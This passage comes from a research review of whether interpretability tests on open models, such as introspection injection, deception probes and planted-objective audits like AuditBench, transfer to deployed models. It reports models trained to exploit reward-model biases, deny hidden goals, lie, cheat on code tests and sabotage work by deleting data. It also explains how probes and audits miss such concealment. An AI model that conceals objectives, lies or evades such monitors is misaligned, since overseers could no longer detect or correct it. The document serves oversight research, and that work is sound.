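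The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, fell from 75.2% without the document to 37.9% with it. A reviewer who developed the prompt on Qwen and then used it on Llama would have concluded that Llama couldn't do the task.

### Could the models just be less sure of "no"?

A study of 14 open models from five families suggests another explanation, that injections may make a model more likely to say "yes" to questions in general. The author repeated the experiment and, under the same injections, asked each model whether it detected a thought and also asked it questions with obvious answers, such as whether the Earth is flat. The author then measured how far each injection moved the log-odds of "yes" against "no". On average across the 14 models, the shift was no larger for the question about thoughts (a difference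 of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16). The difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 for a small Qwen to −2.83 for a larger one.

The best predictor of the shift in log-odds was the model's confidence before injection. Injection tended to pull the log-odds towards zero, so a firm no became less firm.

An invented example shows how a control like Lindsey's could miss this. Suppose an injection halves the log-odds of "yes" on every question. On whether the Earth is flat, the model moves from −10 to −5, and its probability of saying yes is still only 0.7%. On the question about thoughts, it moves from −4 to −2, and the probability rises to 12%. Someone who counts answers will see yes responses to the question about thoughts and almost none to the other, and may conclude that the model has noticed something. Once the model has said yes, continued steering supplies the concept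 it names. Such a model could pass all four of Lindsey's criteria with no access to its own state.

The author also asked models about one concept while injecting another. A model that could detect what was in its activations should be more likely to answer yes to a question about oceans when the injected concept is oceans than when it is something else. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant increase.

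This explanation fits some open models better than others. A researcher on *Latent Introspection* replied that the 14-model study kept the injection running while the model answered, whereas theirs stopped it before the question. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel's earlier write-up of the Qwen work, gives enough figures for a rough check. With the explanatory document, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1%, or about 5 in log-odds. On factual questions, the average probability rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, or about 1.6 in log-odds. If injection simply pulled all answers towards even odds, the answers to the factual questions should have moved further, because the model was more certain of them. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found large moves on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so uncertainty probably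 explains part of the effect.

Another problem is that an injection makes the model's state unusual, and the model may be reporting only that. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Claude's pattern in the ordinary test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt was odd. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported anything, so the test revealed little about it.

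Smaller models may have a limited form of introspection that the yes-or-no question is too crude to reveal. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the question couldn't distinguish introspection from a shift in the model's output scores. But the model could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection if the injection was in an early layer.

### A circuit that appears during post-training

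Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They describe two groups of features. *Gate* features push the model towards answering no and are most active when there is no injection. *Evidence carriers* respond to injections in many directions and reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers reset the main gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model report an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

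This is evidence against the idea that some concepts merely point towards "yes". If they did, the reverse of a direction that points towards "yes" should point towards "no". But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported a thought both when the researchers injected the difference between the two concepts and when they injected its reverse. It is weaker evidence against the uncertainty explanation, since features that make the model less sure of "no" could look much like a suppressed gate.

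The ability depends on post-training. Macar and colleagues could follow its development in OLMo 3.1 32B because the model's developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, and after training on example answers, the model raised so many false alarms that its reports were uninformative. It began to distinguish injections from controls after *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour one over the other. When the researchers trained the model on the favoured answers alone, the ability didn't appear. The subject of the training data had little effect.

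Post-training can also hide a model's ability to detect injected thoughts. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore make it deny injected ones too.

### Three ways to read the zero

The researcher who got no successes on Llama 405B drew a "weakly held" conclusion that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, probably the training that gives Claude its character, at the scale of a frontier model. The zero fits that explanation, but it fits two others as well:

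| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's post-training produces the ability | Base versions of Claude fail the test | Open models from other companies detect injections too |
| Claude's scale produces it | The most capable Claude models did best | Gemma detects injections with 27 billion parameters, and capability predicted little among the other Claude models |
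| Neither does, and the test missed it in Llama | Lederman and Mahowald found much more detection at an earlier layer | They scored answers less strictly |

All three explanations predict the zero result, so it can't help us choose between them. Other experiments can, and they point mainly to a fault in the test. The researcher had cited the gates as a finding about Anthropic's models, which would have better supported the first explanation, but Macar and colleagues found them in open models.

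The explanations could each be partly true. A common kind of preference training might give most chat models some ability to notice an injection, while Claude's particular training might make it more willing to report one. Lindsey found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained less to refuse, so willingness to answer varies even among one company's models.

### Who could run the deciding test

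The 14-model study's author raised the uncertainty explanation in the comments under the Llama 405B result. The other researcher liked it but pointed out that the study included no Anthropic models, so it couldn't show whether Claude's post-training had produced something different. The deciding experiment would be to inject one concept into Claude while asking about another, and "only someone at Anthropic could run it". The study's author agreed that the experiments would have to be repeated on Claude, and took the similar false alarm rates of large open models and Claude Opus 4.1 as a sign that the models were alike. This is weak evidence, because a model that always answers no has the same false alarm rate.

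The open-model results cast doubt on the Claude result without refuting it. Llama 3.1 70B passed the ordinary injection test but couldn't distinguish an injection from an odd prompt, so passing the test doesn't prove that a model has access to its own state. Claude may also pass without that access, or it may have an ability that Llama lacks.

Reviewers can still use tests on open models to decide what to request from Anthropic. It could publish how far injections moved Claude's log-odds on both kinds of question, and run the trials with mismatched concepts and odd prompts. Researchers can keep improving these controls without Claude. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports finding no earlier study that combined all the known controls, and adds a comparison with a disturbance that affects the model as strongly as the injection does.

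### A finding that carried over better

In Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text. The resulting directions responded to situations that implied an emotion without naming it, such as the death of a user's dog that morning.

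The directions also predicted Claude's preferences. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then turned the choices into *Elo* ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more tended to have higher ratings, and those that activated "hostile" more tended to have lower ones. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations raised the ratings, and adding "hostile" lowered them. The researchers claim only that Claude has "functional emotions", which need not involve any feeling.

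In the same month, *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated this part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same number of emotions and stories.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of a positive direction with preference | 0.71 (blissful) | 0.70 (content) |
| Correlation of the hostile direction with preference | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Rating change from adding the positive direction | +212 | −4.6 |
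| Rating change from adding the hostile direction | −303 | +0.7 |
| Across 35 emotions, correlation between a direction's link with preference and its steering effect | 0.85 | −0.96 |

Hong says that 9 of 11 criteria passed, but the summary table shows ten passes and one failure. The tenth pass is the last row above, which passed because the criterion ignored the sign. Hong chose Llama 3.1 8B because it gave the best results of several open models screened, so a model picked at random might do worse.

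The findings about reading emotions replicated well in Llama. Its directions matched the intended emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios and predicted preferences about as well as Claude's. The steering result did not replicate, as the effects were at least 40 times smaller than Claude's and had the opposite sign. Hong attributes the opposite sign to Llama rejecting unsafe activities more strongly when steered towards positive emotions, and the smaller effects to Llama's weaker preferences. Weaker preferences can't explain much of the difference in size, since Hong estimates that Llama's ratings covered a range only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. Hong also steered a single layer, while Anthropic may have steered several, which could explain more of the difference.

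This reproduction is encouraging evidence that an emotion probe could work outside Claude, but it is closer to a failed reproduction of the claim that raising or lowering an emotion changes how a model behaves.

### Why the emotion result travelled further

Pretraining may explain much of the contrast. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that representing emotions helps a model learn to predict human writing, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Llama and Claude both learned from large amounts of such writing. But noticing that someone has altered its activations doesn't help a model predict ordinary text, and in OLMo the ability appeared only after preference training. Companies do that training in different ways, so abilities that depend on it should vary more between models. This is a reasonable guess based on one example of each kind.

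The tests also differ in what the model must do. A researcher can find an emotion direction by reading the activations, without the model reporting anything about them. In the introspection test, the model must notice a disturbance to its activations, be willing to report it, and write a coherent answer while the disturbance continues. An open model can fail at any of these steps, and training it to deny having thoughts affects only its willingness to report.

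The standard of success also differed. Lindsey's criteria all had to hold in a single answer, whereas most of Hong's needed only a correlation or a count above a threshold that Hong had set. Several open models would have passed the introspection studies if the only requirement had been more detections than false alarms. The emotion study would have failed an important part of the test if Hong had required steering effects of the same sign and similar size. So the contrast between the two findings is real but smaller than it looks from the headline results of "0 of 400" and "9 of 11".

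### A stand-in needs to have the property

A stand-in can test whether a method detects a property only if the stand-in has that property. Suppose a reviewer runs a probe for concealed intent on 1,000 conversations with Qwen, gets no alarms, and later learns that none of the conversations involved concealed intent. The result puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the false alarm rate. It doesn't show what share of real cases the probe would catch, because the conversations contained none.

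Laboratories guard against this with a *positive control*, a sample that they know contains the substance they are testing for. The Llama 405B experiment had no positive control. It didn't show that the same code, grading and strengths could find introspection in any model, so either Llama lacked the ability or the test couldn't detect it. Running the same setup on Gemma 3 27B, at the layer that Macar and colleagues used, would have provided a control. If that run had also found nothing, the author would have had good reason to suspect the setup.

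An open model may have the property even if its answers suggest otherwise. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B denied nearly every injection, but its middle layers contained a strong signal of them. Before concluding that a model lacks a property, a reviewer should try several prompts and layers, and check the probabilities as well as the sampled answers.

If no open model has the property, a reviewer can try to train one to have it. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) did this for one part of introspection by training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to report injected concepts, including some that were not used in training.

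## Does catching planted misbehaviour in open models show that a method would catch the real thing?

To score a detection method, a reviewer needs cases with a known answer, but nobody knows whether the deployed model misbehaves. Researchers therefore train models, which most papers call *model organisms*, to misbehave in a chosen way. They can then count how often a method finds the behaviour and how often it wrongly reports it in a model without it.

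### The auditing game and its open replication

In 2025 Anthropic planted a hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku and had four human teams look for it. Anthropic had trained Claude to exploit biases in *reward models*, whether or not users wanted the result, and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models score an assistant's answers during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective.

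This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it seems. Seth and Sankarapu write that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the data. By their description, the teams differed in data access as well as tools, and training data can reveal an objective without anyone looking inside the model. The teams' sparse autoencoder had also learned its features partly from the documents Anthropic used to plant the objective.

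Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing about 50 biases, such as favouring film recommendations and needless decimal points. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited the biases, and finally to resist questions about its objective. The model also exploited five biases they had left out of the second stage of training, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

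Two black-box techniques that had worked a little on Claude failed on Llama. When researchers had Claude write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, and when they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. On the finished Llama model, both rates were close to zero. An ordinary sparse autoencoder for Llama contained a feature that was active where the model exploited a bias. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and found the feature by examining prompts from the data they had used to plant the behaviour. They did not run a game with blind teams, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team.

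### AuditBench

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players learn the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained all the models not to confess by showing them answers that kept the secret, and for some models they penalised confessions as well. Using every combination of behaviour and training methods gave 56 models.

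The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were black-box ones that used a second AI model to write a large batch of varied prompts. The most successful of these had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. None of the five white-box tools did as well. Steering the audited model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steering often produced confessions to faults that the model didn't have, and these misled the agent.

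The value of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted through | Training against confession | Average change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good answers only | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Good answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions penalised too | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions penalised too | −3.8 points |

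A reviewer who had tested only the models in the first row would have concluded that looking inside a model helps, although black-box tools did better even there. On those models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to describe another model's activations), and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

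A better investigator than the agent might have made more of the evidence from the white-box tools. On a model that cheats at programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. *AuditBench* also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. For a safety claim, the reviewer would need to know what the agent reports about a model with no planted behaviour.

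### Probes for deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built probes for deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on pairs of texts in which the model stated facts under instructions to be honest or to deceive. Seth and Sankarapu cite AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The earlier figure of 95 to 99% caught at 1% false alarms also comes from these probes.

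Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe classifies an answer by its average score over all tokens. With the threshold set on whole answers, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in one role-playing test, down from 96% with the original threshold. Because the corrected threshold is stricter, the original must have produced false alarms on more than 1% of the honest answers used to set it.

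Cooney and colleagues then compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies planted by training. For the planted lies, they trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The table gives median *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares: the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly.

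| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

An AUROC of 0.75 is consistent with a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If honest and deceptive scores follow normal curves with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 8.5% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. If such a probe flagged nothing in 10,000 conversations, that would rule out only concealment rates above roughly 35 in 10,000.

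Training was not the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the lies about gender, Apollo's probe still did no better than chance, so it seems unable to detect that kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline. The only detector that still did well, scoring 0.82, was a language model that read the written reasoning. It had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

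Other tests of lie detectors support the same conclusion. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that the best detector overall was a language model reading the transcript, but only a probe trained on the benchmark's own lies caught lies that depend on what the lying model knows. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also finds that the standard detectors often fail when the transcript doesn't show the lie. A developer would most need a probe in these cases, because reading the transcript would not reveal the lie.

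Fine-tuned lie detectors have the same problem as linear probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on one false claim of inability transferred to another, in chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned surface features of each kind of lie. They also point out that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that some probes presented as deception probes are in effect lie detectors. Such a probe could therefore miss concealed intent even if it caught every lie.

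Deception might be easier to detect in a large deployed model than in a smaller stand-in. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that deception probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on reasoning versions. Cooney and colleagues saw all their detectors improve with capability across 31 open models, though only on prompted lies. But in the one result they cite from a proprietary model, researchers at Anthropic found that probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

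### A threshold set on another model

Suppose a probe's scores for honest answers on Qwen average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for deceptive answers average 4 with the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest answers and catches 95% of deceptive ones. The table applies the same threshold to two invented deployed models. The probe separates honest from deceptive answers equally well in all three models, so its AUROC is the same.

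| | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | False alarms | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | average 0, spread 1 | average 4, spread 1 | 1% | 95% |
| Deployed model with stretched scores | average 0.5, spread 1.5 | average 6.5, spread 1.5 | 11% | over 99% |
| Deployed model with lower scores | average −1, spread 1 | average 3, spread 1 | 0.04% | 75% |

On 10,000 honest conversations, Qwen would produce about 100 false alarms, the model with stretched scores 1,100, and the one with lower scores 4. The last count is low because of the threshold, so it isn't evidence that the model is unusually honest. The reviewer can't tell from the Qwen data which row applies, because a model's typical scores depend on the size and position of its activations.

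Real models differ this much even on a test that needs no probe. Cooney and colleagues asked models with no planted behaviour whether they had particular hidden behaviours. For four of these behaviours, 17.5 to 20% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers were false confessions, compared with 0 to 2.5% for two Qwen models. A reviewer who measured this interview's false-alarm rate on Qwen would have underestimated the rate on Llama by a factor of about eight.

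The developer can correct the probe's false-alarm rate without any examples of deception. It can run the probe on a large set of ordinary conversations with the deployed model, nearly all of them honest, and set the threshold above 99% of their scores. Cooney and colleagues set thresholds this way for every model. The conversations must resemble the ones that the developer will test, since a threshold set on short, simple requests may not suit an agent's long records. Measuring the share of deception that the probe catches is much harder, because it requires known cases of deception in the deployed model. In the experiments above, setting a new threshold for each model did not prevent the collapse on trained lies.

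### Planted behaviour can be too easy to read

Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces in its activations that have little to do with the planted behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 models with planted behaviours, along with the original models, on random web text. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens and translated it into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web text was unrelated to cats.

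An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted, because every training example shared one theme and a constant bias towards that theme improved their predictions. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

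A fault that a deployed model picked up during ordinary training would probably be closer to the mixed case. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the training that produced the behaviour. Someone who planted the behaviour has that copy, but developers may not know which stage of training produced a natural fault.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the models showed a given quirk about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points. They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on the models.

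How easily the four methods revealed a quirk still depended heavily on how the model was trained. No ranking of the seven training methods held across all quirks, methods and models. The most realistic training method, which worked the quirk into the model's original preference training, often gave the least readable models. Quirks were usually much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model with the planted behaviour. So a method can succeed on one stand-in and fail on another that behaves the same way, only because the two were trained differently.

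### Planted behaviour can also be too hard to read

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the bias in results from planted models doesn't always run in the same direction, which makes successes on these models harder to discount. They measured how much of the original model's general ability had survived the planting in 19 models from the *Lottery* collection. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models with better general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and better chat (0.61). Clumsy training had damaged some of the others, which repeated themselves in ordinary conversation.

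In a second collection, the researchers had trained small Gemma models to use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car, and to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, such a model might give no reason. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most. These are correlations, mostly for one tool, but a developer could use them to argue that a method that fails on a damaged stand-in might still work on an undamaged deployed model.

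### Is the planted liar lying?

A test also needs correct labels, and a model trained to say false things may not be lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares levels of deception in animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the opossum. Safety researchers worry about deception that is more like the poker player's, and a probe that detects one kind may not detect the other.

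Smith and colleagues describe two further problems. A model told to deceive may only be playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. To rule out reflexes and changed beliefs, researchers must show that the model holds the belief it denies, which is itself a form of lie detection.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open planted-behaviour models and found limited evidence of such beliefs. One earlier model was supposed to believe that the user was a woman, but they found that it assumed a man in 23% of new situations. Their own versions acted on the planted gender in 60 to 78% of cases. Labels can be unreliable in prompted tests too. When Hopkins and colleagues had another AI model check their labels, about a quarter of the labels changed.

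Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If a model believes a falsehood, a probe for lying should not flag it when the model repeats it, but the benchmark will count this as a miss. If every "lie" in the test involves playing a character, a probe that detects role-play will score well but may miss deception when the model isn't playing one.

### What a failure on planted cases is worth

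Defenders of planted tests reply that if a method can't find a behaviour that researchers instilled with heavy-handed training, there is little reason to trust it to find a fault that arose in ordinary training and left fainter traces. This is a good argument, and it implies that planted models are more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. In *AuditBench*, for example, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the agent little on any type of model. A developer whose safety claim rests on either tool should explain why its own model is different.

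The argument assumes that the planted case is the easier one. A developer could object that training had damaged the open model, that the model didn't hold the belief it denied, or that the investigator misused good evidence. A reviewer can check all three by testing the open model's general abilities, looking for the belief in unrelated tasks, and giving the tool's raw output to a stronger investigator. If the method still fails, the argument about easy cases holds.

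### What a perfect score would allow

Suppose a method found all 14 of the *AuditBench* behaviours. If its true miss rate is m and the behaviours are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − m)¹⁴, which falls to 5% when m = 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 0.19. A perfect score therefore still allows a miss rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, the method would need to find 59 behaviours without a miss, and to lower it to 1%, 299.

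The 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, each planted four times in the same Llama model, so they are no more independent than several versions of Qwen. A perfect score on them therefore wouldn't justify the upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate that 56 independent tests would give. Actual scores are also far from perfect. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a red-teaming agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 61%.

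These limits hold only if the real fault is drawn at random from the same population as the planted ones. Researchers chose the 14 behaviours because they could describe them, train them in and recognise them afterwards. The 14 could not have included a fault that nobody thought of, and the calculation puts no limit on how often a method would miss such a fault.

An audit's miss rate can greatly affect how much a clean result supports a safety claim. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the deployed model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit misses 19% of hidden objectives and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. On the hardest *AuditBench* models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, a miss rate of about 78%. At that miss rate, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%.

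A developer can plant behaviours in its own model, as Anthropic did in the auditing game, so that it doesn't have to generalise from a stand-in to the deployed model. Anthropic has since trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and run a blind audit on them. A high detection rate in that audit would apply to Anthropic's own model, but only to sabotage that Anthropic had planted.

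## What further evidence would connect the result to the deployed model?

A reviewer who gets the probe for concealed intent to work on an open model has tested the method claim. To draw conclusions about the deployed model, the reviewer also needs evidence for the linking assumption. The reviewer can gather some of that evidence with an ordinary API account, but the rest depends on what the developer is willing to do or show.

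### A stand-in from the same developer

The simplest step is to use an open model from the company whose claim is under review. For an OpenAI model, that could be gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, and for a Google model, Gemma. A company probably reuses data, code and post-training methods from one model to the next, so this choice should remove several differences between the tested model and the deployed one.

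It is unclear how much it helps if the two models share a family or company. In the transfer experiments by Armstrong's team, a shared family made no difference to refusal, though it helped with science questions when the map was fitted on ordinary questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from the same company, responded to new instructions in almost unrelated ways.

Keeping Qwen in the test would also be useful. If the probe detects 80% of concealing conversations on both gpt-oss and Qwen, the differences between the two companies' training don't seem to affect its performance. If it detects 80% on one and 20% on the other, some difference between the models does affect it, and the reviewer has to identify that difference before guessing which of the two the deployed model resembles.

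Not every developer has a suitable open model. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute in which Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as an open-source proxy for its own model. GPT-2 was adequate for trying out evaluation software, which was the trial's purpose, but a reviewer could learn almost nothing from it about Claude's activations.

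### What the developer can disclose

Developers say little about how they build their models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put this down mainly to competition, since a better architecture or training method saves a rival a lot of computing power. A reviewer can still ask narrow questions whose answers give away little:

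- Do the open model and the deployed model use the same tokenizer and the same kind of attention?
- Did both go through the same training for honesty and refusal?
- Did the open model learn from the deployed model's outputs?
- Is the version behind the API the one that the safety report describes?

A yes answer to the third question is weaker evidence than it seems. Szablewski's team found that quirks were usually much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitation, so two models can share a behaviour without sharing the traces that a probe detects.

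The last question matters because a developer could test one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which identifies the model without revealing anything about it. These answers help a reviewer assess the linking assumption only if the reviewer knows which similarities between the two models the probe depends on, and these are usually unknown.

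### Agreement through the API

If the API offers log-probabilities, the reviewer can measure how closely each candidate model's answers match the deployed model's and pick the closest. In the Meta study, the pairs of models with the most similar predictions also tended to agree most on which sentences mattered.

For concealed intent, the reviewer could give both models a secret instruction, ask whether they have one, and compare the two models' log-odds of "yes" versus "no". If the deployed model admits the secret 2% of the time, a hundred sampled answers would contain no admission in about 13% of attempts, whereas one query with log-probabilities gives the figure directly. Bucknall and colleagues recommend offering log-probabilities to evaluators for this reason. Developers hesitate because outsiders can use them to infer architectural details, such as the width of the residual stream, but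 a contract could forbid that.

Close agreement would support the assumption that the two models behave similarly when they have something to hide. It wouldn't show that they have similar internal representations of concealment, which the probe relies on.

### A precedent from METR

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three types of outside assessment. A confirmatory assessment checks the developer's own evaluation by re-running it, reviewing its method, or examining the reasoning that led from the results to the safety conclusion. A robustness assessment tests the robustness of the developer's work using the outside assessors' own methods. The third type provides the developer with extra expertise or staff.

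Rebuilding the developer's probe on Qwen is confirmatory and closest to a review of method. The Forum notes that open models can help assessors replicate tests, but that replication may need a nearly identical model. It adds that a review of method can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. To catch those, someone has to run the method on the deployed model.

OpenAI and METR did something similar in 2025, outside interpretability. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune it to make it dangerous, and asked METR and others to review its method. METR says the first draft it received contained preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini. After METR made 17 recommendations, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b itself. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the recommendations, while METR counted eight as implemented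 and one as partly addressed.

So METR could criticise the method without access to results from gpt-oss-120b, the model that mattered. One of its urgent requests was for further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and re-ran all the models. A flaw like this affects every model that takes the test, so it matters little which one the reviewers saw first. The final answer still came from gpt-oss-120b, so nobody had to assume that it resembled o4-mini.

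METR also describes problems that a reviewer would want to settle in advance. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for what counts as dangerous biological capability, but did not reveal them, so outsiders can't tell how close the results came to those thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

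### A paired test of the probe

The same arrangement would work for concealed intent, with the reviewer's prediction published before the developer runs anything:

1. The reviewer builds the probe on the stand-in and writes down the full recipe, including the rules for choosing the layer and the threshold. The threshold must come from a separate batch of ordinary conversations. A developer that set it just above the highest score in its 10,000 test conversations would be certain to find no concealment in them.
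2. The reviewer prepares a test set that the developer hasn't seen. In 200 conversations, a hidden instruction tells the model to pursue some goal and deny it. If the model confesses, the reviewer replaces the conversation. The reviewer also publishes a cryptographic hash of the set, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the set later.
3. The reviewer runs the test on the stand-in, then publishes a predicted range for the deployed model and says which results would count against the developer.
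4. The developer runs the code on the stand-in too. Its scores should match the reviewer's. If they don't, something is wrong with the developer's setup, and it should be fixed before anyone interprets a result from the deployed model.
5. The developer runs the test on the deployed model and hands over every score. It reports the share caught at the threshold that it used in its original safety report.

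The threshold in the last step can greatly change the prediction. If the stand-in's scores follow the same pattern as Qwen's in the earlier threshold example, the threshold of 2.33 used there would raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 honest conversations, but the developer reported no alarms. A threshold of 4 would reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.3, but it would also reduce the share of concealing conversations caught from 95% to 50%. A developer that reports no alarms is probably using a threshold near 4, so the prediction should be based on the 50% catch rate.

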